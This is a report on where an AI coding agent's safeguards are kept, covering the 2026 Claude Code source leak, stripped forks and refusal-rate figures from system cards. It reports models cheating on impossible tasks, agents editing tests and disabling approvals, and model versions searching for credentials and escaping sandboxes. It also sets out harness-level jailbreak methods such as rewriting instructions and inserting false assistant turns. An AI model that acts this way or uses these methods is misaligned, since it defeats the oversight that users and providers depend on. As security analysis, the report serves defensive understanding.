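# Safeguards Held in Client Code: What Happens to a Deployed Model's Restrictions When Its Harness Is Modified or Redistributed

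## Where a deployed model's restrictions are kept

A deployed AI model is a trained model that a company runs for other people to use. Training puts some of the restrictions on what it will do into its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The provider's servers apply others to each incoming request. The rest depend on the client, the program on the user's machine, to enforce them. Whoever controls the machine can change these safeguards by editing the program or by using a different one that connects to the same servers.

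Where a restriction is kept became more important with coding agents, in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The model itself only produces text, while the software around it, called the harness, assembles its input, runs its tools and determines which of its proposed actions are carried out. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts tools, memory, sandboxes and permission boundaries as parts of the harness, separate from the model's own abilities. The harness and the client overlap but are not the same, since a harness can also run remotely. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic lets developers access its Claude models directly through a harness they write themselves, or use a ready-made harness that runs on managed infrastructure. When a coding agent runs on a laptop, most of its harness is usually on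 the laptop too.

### One request, from the laptop to the model and back

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The client sends more than the sentence the programmer typed. It first includes standing instructions, which are the client's defaults unless the user has supplied others, and a list of the tools the model may request: the client's own, some that the provider runs, and any that the user has plugged in. Several messages follow, including one that describes the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses a command can reach) and tells the model when to ask the user before running something. The working directory comes next, and the typed sentence comes last.

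The first safeguard on the path is therefore the client's written instructions, which may tell the model to leave certain files alone or refuse certain kinds of work. The model will often comply, but the user can rewrite the instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes such guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule".

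The provider first checks the account behind a request. Anthropic requires every request to include a key that authenticates the account, and only the provider can decide which keys work. The key doesn't identify the program that sent the request. After the account check, OpenAI's server builds a prompt in an order it sets: the system message, the tools, the instructions, then everything else. The server writes the system message, but the client determines the tools and instructions.

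A classifier, a separate model that looks for prohibited content, may stop the request at this stage. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several current Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request, in which case the reply names the policy area. The developer can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model, so a block on one model may not apply to others.

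If a request gets past the classifier, the model may still decline it because of its training. Anthropic distinguishes this from a classifier's block, although the client receives both under the label "refusal". A classifier can also intervene after the model has begun to answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes responses that end partway, while they are being streamed to the user.

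The model returns either a final message or a request to run a tool. At this point nothing on the laptop has changed. The harness then decides whether to run the command, using two safeguards that people often confuse. A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action, and a sandbox limits what the action can touch once it runs. Gertler and colleagues distinguish them because each can fail while the other works. A properly isolated process can still delete the wrong files inside its own workspace, and no approval policy can contain a process that has already escaped its sandbox. A sandbox can also cover less than a user might assume. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the client's own command tool, so tools the user has plugged in must enforce their own limits.

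The client then appends the tool's result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. One turn can take hundreds of these rounds, and each new request goes through the provider's checks.

The provider can log what reaches it, within the terms it has agreed with the customer. For customers who have chosen zero data retention, for example, OpenAI keeps a decryption key but none of the data. The client can keep its own log of commands and approvals, and can send its maker reports of usage and errors, known as telemetry. A user who controls the client controls both its local log and its telemetry.

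| Point on the path | Safeguard | Where it runs | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client assembles the request | Client instructions | User's machine | The user, or whoever supplied the client |
| Request arrives | Account check | Provider's servers | The provider |
| Before the answer | Input classifier | Provider's servers | The provider |
| During the answer | Trained refusal | Weights, on the provider's servers | The developer, by further training |
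| As the answer leaves | Output classifier | Provider's servers | The provider |
| Before and while a tool runs | Permission prompt, sandbox | User's machine | The user, or an employer who administers the machine |
| Throughout | Server log | Provider's servers | The provider, within its retention terms |
| Throughout | Local log, telemetry | User's machine | The user, or whoever supplied the client |

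The table describes a model that stays on its provider's machines. If people can download the weights, the user may hold every row.

### What the server can take as fact

The client supplies most of what the model reads in this exchange, including the standing instructions, the list of available tools and how they behave, and the conversation so far. The server can read all of it but ordinarily has no independent information about whether it is accurate.

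Anthropic's interface is stateless. It keeps nothing between requests, so the client sends the full conversation history every time. Earlier turns labeled as the assistant's may not have come from Claude, and the label is evidence only that the client sent them. Developers can write such turns for legitimate reasons, such as giving the model a sample answer to imitate.

The priority of text in a prompt also depends on where the client puts it. Bolin lists four roles that indicate how much weight the model should give each part of a prompt, in descending order of priority: system, developer, user and assistant. On several Claude models, a client can also add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start.

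Tool descriptions give the model information about the laptop. When Codex sends the model a message saying that commands run inside a sandbox, that message is separate from the sandbox itself, so a modified client could send the message without providing the sandbox. The model would then keep reasoning from a false description.

Providers can check parts of this. Anthropic cryptographically signs the blocks of Claude's reasoning that it sends to the client, and the server verifies the signature when a block returns, so a client cannot pass off its own reasoning as the model's. For certain accounts and models, the server also returns an error if the system prompt, the tools or the messages before such a block have changed since. A client can avoid the error by dropping the blocks, and the request then goes through without the model seeing its earlier reasoning. The check can show that the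 instructions are the same as they were a few rounds ago, but not that they originally came from the official client. The same limit applies to Anthropic's message threads, which are in beta, because the client still writes the start of the thread. The server then holds the conversation for a short time, and the client sends only what is new.

### Two kinds of jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" covers two acts that have little in common technically.

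A model-level jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse, with the surrounding software unchanged. For example, a developer might train a model never to swear, and a user might get it to swear by asking for a scene in which a pirate drops an anchor on his foot. The request gets around a restriction in the model's weights, so it would probably work through any client that delivered it.

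A harness-level jailbreak is a change to the software around a model that removes or replaces restrictions kept in that software rather than in the model. For example, a homework helper's client might include an instruction to discuss only mathematics. If a pupil rewrites that instruction in his own copy and asks for a pancake recipe, the model will give him one because it was never trained to refuse such requests.

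The remedies also differ. The developer can counter the pirate by training the model further or putting a classifier on the server, and either change reaches every user at once. A better instruction in the next version of the client won't stop the pupil, because he can rewrite that one too, so the maker has to move the rule to the server or do without it.

Some cases involve both the harness and the model's training. Someone might alter a client to insert a false earlier turn in which the model appears to have agreed already, which changes the harness in order to get past a trained refusal. Replacing the system prompt with one written to talk the model out of refusing does the same. Ordinary client instructions also depend on both, because the model has been trained to follow them, but deleting them changes only the harness and leaves that training intact. A rough test for most cases is to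 send the same request to the same model with none of the client's instructions attached. If the model complies, the restriction was in the harness. If it still declines, removing the harness was not enough, and anyone who got an answer also influenced the model's judgement.

### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force asked how people with different clearances could share one computer when any of them might be hostile and all of them could write programs. The panel's answer, described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small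 enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson gave a reason for each condition. Tampering destroys the mechanism's validity, so the mechanism can no longer provide security. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. If nobody can establish that the mechanism works in all cases, there is no basis for certifying the system. Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell machine of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism did not help, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

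A client-held restraint, such as an instruction forbidding some kind of work, fails the condition of being tamper-proof against a user who wants to remove it, because it is text or code on the user's own disk. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts alteration by hand as just as fatal as alteration by program. The restraint also fails the separate condition of being always invoked. Even if nobody could edit the official client, a provider that accepts requests from other programs will receive some that never passed through the client's check. The restraint could meet only the condition of being verifiable. A permission rule can be a few lines long, and an auditor could confirm that it is correct, but her finding would cover only the copy she read, not the one running on a user's laptop.

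Anderson's scheme also assumed positive identification of every user, protected communications, and physical security for the machine and its terminals. His hostile user had an account on a guarded computer, whereas the user of a coding agent owns the computer.

The other layers also fall short of this standard, but for a different reason. A classifier on the provider's servers is out of the user's reach and can run on every request, and much the same is true of a refusal trained into weights that never leave those servers. However, neither can be tested exhaustively. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *EvoSafeHarness* that such training makes compliant behaviour more likely without providing a deterministic boundary. The two kinds of jailbreak therefore exploit different gaps, since the pupil gets his recipe by altering the check, while the pirate swears because nobody could test the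 refusal on every possible sentence.

The pupil's case matches an entry in MITRE's public list of common software weaknesses. *CWE-602* covers servers that rely on checks run in the client for their own protection. In one example, the client logs the user in and then sends a command to change an address. The server assumes that the login took place, so an attacker can remove the login step from the client and send only the command.

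MITRE advises duplicating every client-side security check on the server. For a coding agent, this works for only some safeguards. A provider can check incoming requests for kinds of work it does not want its model to do, but it cannot duplicate the question "may I delete this file?", because the deletion happens on the user's computer and the server receives only text about it. MITRE notes that client-side checks can still be useful against an attacker, since input that the unmodified client would have rejected may indicate an attack if it reaches the server.

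### Restraining the user and protecting the user

CWE-602 concerns mechanisms meant to protect the server, but many safeguards held in the client serve another purpose. A sandbox on a programmer's laptop protects her files from commands that the model got wrong and from commands planted through prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to make the agent act against its user's wishes by hiding instructions in a web page, document or email that it reads. The programmer wants the sandbox to work, so her ability to disable it is not a flaw.

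An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much a harness's protection depends on who controls the machine it runs on. They had a system design a separate protective harness for each of fifteen pairings of a model with a field of work, then tested the harnesses against direct attacks, in which the user makes the harmful request, and indirect attacks, in which the harmful instruction arrives in outside content. On average, the new harnesses cut the success rate of direct attacks from 50.9% to 12.6% and of indirect attacks from 40.4% to 7.4%, while the agents' score on legitimate tasks fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. The experiment assumed that the attacker could not modify the harness code. For indirect attacks, this assumption is reasonable even on a user's laptop, because the author of a malicious web page does not control the reader's machine. For direct attacks, it holds if a bank, for example,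 runs the agent on its own servers for its customers. It fails if the malicious user owns the machine, and direct attacks by someone who has removed the harness would probably succeed at a rate closer to the original 50.9%.

Users therefore have a reason to remove a safeguard that restrains them, but little or no reason to remove one that protects them. Approvals do interrupt the user, and tighter isolation cuts an agent off from things it needs for its work, as Gertler and colleagues point out. People sometimes switch off these protections out of impatience, but they bear the consequences themselves, so nobody else has to stop them.

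Whether a safeguard protects or restrains the user depends on who the user is. An approval prompt that protects a freelancer's files may seem to an employee like a restraint imposed by her company. A client instruction against writing malicious software restrains the user to protect people who never use the client.

The agent itself, or someone who redistributes the client, can also remove a protective safeguard. Coding agents now write parts of their own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, then disables the approval that governed the tool. Each of these steps can look harmless on its own. Once a client's code is in circulation, as the code of Anthropic's Claude Code has been, someone can also change it and pass the copy on, and the person who installs that copy may lose a protection she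 would have chosen to keep.

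## The Claude Code source exposure and the forks that followed

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its command-line coding agent, with a 59.8 MB source map it had not meant to publish. The file gave access to about 512,000 lines of the client's readable source code. Within hours, people had copied the code to GitHub, and some had begun to modify it.

### The packaging error

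Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript, with descriptive names and comments. Before a release, a build tool converts this into compact JavaScript that people can hardly read. A source map links each part of the compact version to the original line, so programmers can trace errors. Companies that keep their source private normally leave the map out of the released package.

Accounts differ on how the source map exposed the code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* says the map contained the full source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* and the security company Zscaler say it pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. In either case, anyone who installed the package could get the code without breaking into anything.

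An early theory was that the exposure came from a bug in Bun, the tool that built the package. AkitaOnRails (2026) quotes Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, who rejected this because the bug affects a web development server that Claude Code doesn't use. Zscaler and Trend Micro instead say that Bun produces a full source map by default and nobody had set the package to exclude it.

Anthropic called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said his team had got one of the manual steps in the release process wrong, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Claude Code leak*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quotes an outside researcher who thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. Nolan also notes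 that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

The exposed code included most of the coding agent components described earlier as running on the laptop. Zscaler lists the loop that calls the model and runs its tools, the permission logic, the telemetry, the sign-in process and the system prompts. The code did not include the model's weights, Anthropic's safety pipelines or its users' data.

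Users had therefore been running this program in its compact form and could already alter it. Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before, and Axios reports that Anthropic responded with a takedown notice. The exposure made such changes much easier, because a programmer could now read the permission logic instead of reconstructing it. It also revealed functions that Anthropic had built but not released.

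### Copies and rewrites

Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, posted a link to the code on X at about 4:23 a.m. New York time, according to Verdent, which sells its own coding agent. The post drew more than 30 million views.

Estimates of how many people copied the code vary widely. Root.cz's *Anthropic omylem zveřejnil zdrojové kódy Claude Code, probíhá přepis do jiných jazyků* reported more than 41,500 copies of one repository (a project's folder on GitHub). Zscaler saw up to 82,000 forks of some repositories, while the network that GitHub later disabled had about 8,100. These figures probably cover different repositories at different times. They are also a poor measure of how many altered clients existed, since a GitHub user can fork a repository with one click and leave the code unchanged.

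Some programmers rewrote the client instead of copying it. Shrivastava recounts in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core architecture in Python and published the result as Claw-Code before sunrise. Others worked on a version in Rust. Root.cz reports that the rewriting project collected 50,000 stars (GitHub bookmarks) in two hours. One person with a coding agent did in a night what might have taken a team of programmers months, although a rebuilt core is not necessarily a complete or reliable replacement.

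Verdent reports that the maker of one fork of the original code advertised it as Claude Code without telemetry or security instructions and with every experimental feature switched on. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 11:11 UTC on 31 March, less than three hours after Shou's post. Verdent's description of the fork relies largely on the maker's own documentation and includes no test of how the altered client behaves.

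### What removing telemetry changes

Some telemetry is product analytics, which is data on how people use a product and whether they like it. The exposed code contained a system that tracked when users swore or expressed frustration, and Cherny said Anthropic used it as one sign of whether people were having a good experience. If a fork drops this tracking, Anthropic knows a little less about how its users feel, but nobody loses any protection.

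Other telemetry could help a provider investigate abuse. The Slop, a site that retold The Register's coverage, reports that Claude Code sends a user ID, session ID, version and platform when it starts. An investigator might use this data to connect related sessions or notice an unusual client. Reports of local events could also show whether a person approved a command before it ran. If a fork sends none of this, the provider has less evidence to work with.

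Anthropic still receives the conversation, whichever client sends it. Someone who used the fork to write malicious software with Claude would send Anthropic the instructions, the code and any command output the model needed to see, all under an account that Anthropic could suspend. Anthropic's servers can also record the time and number of requests. Anthropic would lose only information about events on the laptop that never entered the conversation.

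According to The Slop, a pseudonymous researcher discussing the leak told The Register that Anthropic keeps a copy of every file Claude looks at. A remote model can read a file only if the client sends its contents in the request, so a fork without telemetry still sends them. How long Anthropic keeps them depends on its retention terms with the customer, which editing the client doesn't change.

Even before the leak, a careful abuser could block or falsify telemetry. Telemetry is more useful against people who don't bother to do so, and a ready-made fork lets more people avoid telemetry without any skill. Many of them will have ordinary reasons, such as an employer's rule against sending usage data to outside companies.

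### What removing the security instructions changes

The security instructions were text and did not themselves block anything. Verdent describes them as additions that the client makes to the system prompt in certain contexts. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) similarly describes the rest of the prompt as largely fixed passages that set the model's tone, list its tools and give it context about the situation.

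Deleting that text leaves Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's classifiers in place, so a request for ransomware will probably fail from the fork too.

Verdent goes too far in stating that the fork "does not — and cannot — modify how the underlying model responds". The fork cannot modify the weights, but a model's response also depends on its input, which includes the security instructions. Removing them would matter most where training doesn't settle how the model should respond. For example, a company checking its own systems or a thief could use a program that tests many passwords against a login page, and a sentence in the system prompt might determine whether the model asks about authorisation before writing one.

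The fork gave determined users little new access. With a working key and a different harness, they could already reach Claude without Claude Code's instructions, but they had to build that harness or settle for someone else's. The fork saved them most of that work by providing Anthropic's own agent without the instructions.

Claude's trained refusals also apply only while requests go to Claude. According to Verdent, the fork can also connect to OpenAI's models and other services. A user who switches is instead subject to the new model's training and the server-side checks of the company that runs it.

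### What switching on the feature flags changes

A feature flag is a switch that turns a function in a program on or off for some users. Companies use flags to test unfinished work without maintaining two versions of the program. According to Verdent, most of the relevant flags in Claude Code took effect when Anthropic built the program for release, and others took effect while it ran. Someone with the source code can change both kinds.

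Changing a flag can only enable code that is present in the copy. The leak gave many people such code, but not the parts that Anthropic had never written or had kept elsewhere. Zscaler counted 44 flags and Verdent counted 88, perhaps because they defined a flag differently. The fork's documentation reflects this limit, listing only 54 of the 88 flags as building cleanly. The claim to have enabled every experimental feature was therefore an exaggeration by the maker's own count, and even a feature that builds cleanly may not work.

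Some functions also depend on a server. Suppose a flag reveals a button for controlling the agent from a phone. The phone and the laptop may need a server to pass messages between them, and if that server rejects the account, the button won't work. Amplifying analyzed the exposed code and found that Anthropic runs the connection to some outside services through its own infrastructure. The client's code contains only one end of such a connection.

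The same applies to an entitlement, which is a record of what an account may use. If the provider keeps that record on its servers, a user who edits his client to show a premium subscription changes only what his screen displays. He still needs a valid key or account, and the server still controls which models he can use and how much.

Most of these flags hid unfinished functions from users and Anthropic's plans from competitors, and were not meant to stop misuse. Axios lists a "persistent assistant" that keeps working while the user is idle and a function that lets Claude review its latest session for lessons. Trend Micro calls the assistant Kairos and describes it as an agent that acts on things it notices without waiting for a request. Cherny said that most such experiments never reach customers and that he was undecided about Kairos.

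A user who switches on an unfinished background agent mainly risks her own files. She might do so knowingly, but someone who installs a fork with the feature already on may not know it is unfinished.

Other hidden functions protected Anthropic. One, which Trend Micro calls Undercover Mode, was meant to keep the agent from revealing internal names when Anthropic's staff used it on public projects. Others were aimed at competitors who might train their own models on Claude's output. Removing these functions would expose Anthropic to those risks but would not make Claude more willing to help with an attack.

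### The takedown notices

Anthropic tried to stop the copying with notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A copyright owner can use such a notice to have a platform remove material without first going to court. Anthropic based its notices on the copying of its code, not on the act's separate rules against circumventing technical protections.

GitHub normally requires the copyright owner to name each infringing fork. In *A Better DMCA Process*, a 2014 policy statement, GitHub explained that forks can differ considerably from the original project, and that it would separate unnamed forks rather than disable them automatically. However, GitHub sometimes acts against a whole network of linked repositories. After receiving a notice from Anthropic in March 2025, it disabled all 15 repositories in one network because people were still making forks and Anthropic had identified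 every fork it knew of (GitHub, 2025).

The network in 2026 was far larger. Anthropic stated that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the parent, and because there were more than 100 forks, GitHub disabled all of the roughly 8,100 repositories (PiunikaWeb, 2026). That figure counts repositories, though some later accounts, including heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, refer to more than 8,100 takedown requests. Jenkins gives GitHub's totals for 2025 as 2,661 notices and 47,288 affected repositories. The 2026 takedown briefly disabled about a sixth as many repositories as all of the 2025 notices affected.

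Many of the disabled repositories contained no leaked code. Developers who had legitimately forked Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which holds documentation and examples, began to receive notices. One of them had only edited a skill, a set of instructions for the agent. These forks were probably affected because the leaked copy belonged to the same network of linked repositories. Cherny said this was unintentional and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it.

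Anthropic then narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to a PCMag report relayed in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. According to Jenkins, the correction came within hours of the first takedown. The final list was a little over one percent of the repositories GitHub had first disabled.

A notice is a suitable tool against these copies because copyright protects the text of a program, though not what the program does. A programmer who learns that a coding agent sends the tool descriptions before the conversation can write her own agent that does the same. To imitate a rival's software safely, companies have sometimes had one group study the original and a separate group write the replacement, so that nobody could copy the original text.

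Nobody separated people in this way for Claw-Code. Jin had an AI system rewrite the program overnight, and a close translation of someone else's code can infringe copyright even if no line is identical. The project's makers say it contains none of Anthropic's source code. Jenkins doubts that it is original enough to count as an independent work, but notes that the question is legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs.

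Anthropic's copyright claim may have a weakness too. Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own source, and American courts have refused copyright to works that an AI created without a human author. Anthropic could reply that its programmers directed the work and used Claude as a tool. Jenkins treats that as an open question, and the answer would affect both the notices against exact copies and any case against the rewrites.

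Even a successful takedown notice would not restore the missing restrictions. Copies already downloaded continue to work, and anyone who writes a new client can leave out the security instructions. The notices do make altered clients harder to find, which may deter people with a casual interest. The stripped fork's maker last changed it on 1 April, and Verdent found several mirrors of it that month. About two months after the leak, ecosyste.ms showed a message that the fork was blocked during a change of ownership. Claw-Code was still online on 30 April.

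### The risk to people who install a copy

By 1 April, within 24 hours of the leak, a group was offering malware on GitHub disguised as the Claude Code source, according to Trend Micro. The download contained one program that steals passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and another that routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source code leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that the link appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code" before it was removed.

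Trend Micro traces the campaign back to at least February 2026 and found that it had imitated more than 25 software brands with the same malware, so the group did not need Anthropic's code for this. The company also searched GitHub for repositories that used related keywords and had appeared within a week of the leak. It found 104 and confirmed that two distributed malware, though the other 102 were not necessarily safe.

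The criminals' pitch resembled the stripped fork's. Zscaler found that their page promised a working version with "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. If Anthropic's servers enforce those limits, no altered client could have removed them, and anyone who knew that had reason to distrust the offer. It might still have seemed plausible to someone who had just read about a real fork with its restrictions removed.

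A working copy with malicious code hidden in it would be harder to notice. A coding agent already reads files, runs commands and holds the key to its user's account, so a malicious version could misuse all three while appearing to work normally. Zscaler warns that attackers are already spreading such copies, although the case it documents in detail is the fake download. A person who installs an altered copy cannot rely on its permission prompts, because whoever altered it may have changed what the prompts show or when they appear.

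Non-malicious forks can also leave their users exposed. The stripped fork is a snapshot of version 2.1.88, so it doesn't get Anthropic's later security fixes unless someone else ports them. Zscaler points out that attackers can now study the permission logic and the code that runs commands automatically when a user opens a project, then design project files to exploit any flaw they find.

In an unrelated attack, between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC on 31 March, someone published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, in the registry that also distributes Claude Code. Verdent said developers who installed or updated Claude Code from the registry during those three hours may have received one of these versions, and advised them to check their machines and replace their passwords and keys.

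## What safety instructions in the harness add to the model's own refusals

Anthropic has run tests that come close to showing how Claude behaves without Claude Code's security instructions. Verdent's account of the stripped fork included no such test. With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, which reports the model's abilities and safety test results. Several recent cards include tests in which Anthropic gave the model malicious coding requests inside a Claude Code harness. For two of the cards, it made the same requests with and without safety instructions, so the results show how much the instructions change the model's answers when its training stays the same.

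### The same model with and without instructions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes the test's two sets of prompts. Claude should refuse the 49 prompts in the first set, which ask for things that Anthropic's usage policy prohibits, such as malware or software for monitoring someone without their consent. The second set has 61 prompts for work that Claude should do. Some of this work is harmless, and some is dual-use, meaning that both attackers and defenders have reasons to ask for it, as with testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran every prompt ten times, which gave 490 malicious tests and 610 legitimate ones.

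In the first round, the model had Claude Code's standard tools and no safety instructions. Anthropic then repeated the tests after adding a system prompt with extra instructions and a reminder, included with the contents of each file the model read, to consider whether the file was malicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that model's results on the same tests.

| Model | Malicious requests refused, no instructions | Malicious requests refused, with instructions | Legitimate requests completed, no instructions | Legitimate requests completed, with instructions |
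|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 48.16% | 84.29% | 94.43% | 98.52% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |

All five models refused more malicious requests with the instructions. Opus 4.6 failed to refuse in about 82 of the 490 malicious tests without them and in 2 with them. Sonnet 4.5's failures fell from about 181 to 24. The instructions eliminated 87% to 98% of the four newer models' failures and 70% of Opus 4.1's.

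The newer Opus models depended less on the instructions, because they refused more without them. The instructions added 36 percentage points to Opus 4.1's refusal rate, 20 to Opus 4.5's and 16 to Opus 4.6's.

The 490 tests consist of 49 prompts run ten times each. Runs of the same prompt tend to have similar outcomes, so the effective sample is smaller than 490, and each prompt accounts for about two percentage points. With instructions, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differ by roughly one prompt, which is too little to rank them. Opus 4.6 gained 16 points from the instructions, or about eight prompts, which is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since every other model gained more.

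In these tests, all five models completed slightly more legitimate work with the safety instructions, with gains of 1 to 4 points, even though such instructions might be expected to make a model refuse more of it. Anthropic doesn't explain this. Perhaps the system prompt also told the model which security work was acceptable, or made clear that it was working as a programmer's assistant.

That second possibility points to a weakness in the design. The Opus 4.6 card describes the first addition as the Claude Code system prompt with additional instructions, so the model in the first round had none of that prompt, not even the ordinary text about its role. A fork that deletes only the security passages keeps the rest, so its users might see a smaller change than the table shows.

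Anthropic also wrote the instructions and ran the tests, and the instructions may suit these prompts unusually well. The independent experiment by Li and colleagues, described earlier, had a similar result, but their harnesses did more than add text, and they slightly lowered the agents' score on legitimate tasks.

### Requests that need no instructions

In another test from the same cards, the instructions would have added almost nothing. Anthropic gave each model coding tools and 150 prohibited coding requests, with no extra safeguards. Opus 4.6 refused all but one request. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused every request, Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%, and Opus 4.1 refused 96.0%.

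Without safety instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly every request in this test but only 63% in the Claude Code test, most likely because this test's 150 requests were easier to recognise as malicious. Anthropic calls this test saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

Safety training alone can lead a model to refuse plainly harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage people from voting and one to inflame divisions within a country. A version of the model with reduced safety training met 73.3% of the success criteria for the first campaign and 55.1% for the second. The fully trained model refused both, essentially from the first turn.

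Trained refusals are less dependable when harmful intent is harder to see, and they can get worse from one release to the next. In another test, again with no added instructions, Anthropic gave models 112 harmful tasks to carry out by operating a computer, such as collecting data on people without authorisation. Opus 4.7 refused 89.29% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.8, only 81.70%. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 was more willing to start a task without examining what it might be for, and was more likely, for example, to treat collecting public data as a routine technical job. Opus 5 then refused 93.75% of the time, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model.

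A developer who connects a bare client to Claude would get these changes along with each new model. In its own products, Anthropic can compensate for a lapse in training by changing an instruction.

### The file-reading reminder

The paired tests added the system prompt and the reminder together, so they cannot show which one worked. Figures from a later card do not settle the question either. *Claude Code*, a page in a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's refusal rate as 96.72% without the reminder. It lists Sonnet 4.6 at 80.94% with the reminder and Opus 4.6 at 83.31% without it.

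Mythos Preview is a different model from Sonnet 4.6, with different training, and might have refused more under any conditions, so the first two figures don't show that the reminder was useless or harmful. Isolating the reminder's effect would require testing the same model on the same prompts with and without it.

Anthropic appears to have made that comparison. *Section 8*, from the same notes, reports that the reminder added no benefit for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6. By the time of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic had concluded that the reminder no longer gave a measurable security benefit for any model in Claude Code and had removed it. The system prompt therefore probably accounts for most of Opus 4.6's improvement in the paired test. Deleting only the reminder from a copy of the client would have removed very little protection.

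The notes also show how much a high score can depend on the choice of prompts. Opus 4.6 had refused 99.59% of malicious requests with both additions, but scored 83.31% in the Mythos Preview card. That test left out the reminder, but the reminder had made no difference to this model, so its absence can't explain the drop. A likelier cause is the newly added requests to create ransomware, which earlier models failed on, according to *Section 8*. It's unclear from the notes whether Opus 4.6 had the Claude Code system prompt in that test. If it did, the same kind of instructions that had almost eliminated failures on the old prompts were much less effective on the new ones.

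### Later cards and the cost in refused work

For the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards, Anthropic tested every model with the system prompt and without the reminder. Each set now had 61 prompts. Neither card includes a round without the system prompt, so the results measure the model and its instructions together.

| Card | Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
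| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Sonnet 4.6 | 89.34% | 92.88% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Opus 4.7 | 91.15% | 91.83% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Opus 4.8 | 95.08% | 92.12% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% |

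Opus 4.8 appears in both cards, but between May and July its refusal rate fell by almost 6 points and its success rate on legitimate work rose by almost 8. Anthropic attributes such differences to updates to the evaluation. The drop from Opus 4.6's 99.59% to Opus 5's 89.00% therefore doesn't show that Claude became more willing to write malware.

Comparisons within one card are more reliable. In the July results, Sonnet 5 refused about 21 more of the 610 malicious tests than Opus 5 did, but it also failed about 50 more of the 610 legitimate ones. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is to the user. A security team that regularly tests its employer's systems would notice the 50 extra failures, though someone who never does such work might not.

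### An instruction not to cheat

The Mythos Preview notes also describe a test in which Anthropic gave models coding problems with no honest solution, in a harness with tools similar to Claude Code's. Anthropic measured how often each model cheated with and without an instruction against cheating.

| Model | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
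| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 31% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |

The instruction helped every model, though far less than the safety instructions helped in the malicious coding tests. Opus 4.6 still cheated in more than a third of its attempts after being told not to. The sample may also have been small, since all six rates are multiples of 2.5% and could have come from as few as 40 attempts per condition. In that case, Opus 4.6's improvement would amount to three attempts.

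Instructions against cheating on impossible tasks have a weaker effect, possibly because they have to work against the model's disposition to finish what it has started. An instruction to refuse malware can reinforce what the model was already trained to do.

*Claude Code* also reports that earlier versions of Mythos Preview looked for credentials and got around sandboxes, sometimes after Claude Code had explicitly warned them not to.

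An instruction of this kind protects the user, so she has little reason to remove it, but the model may ignore it.

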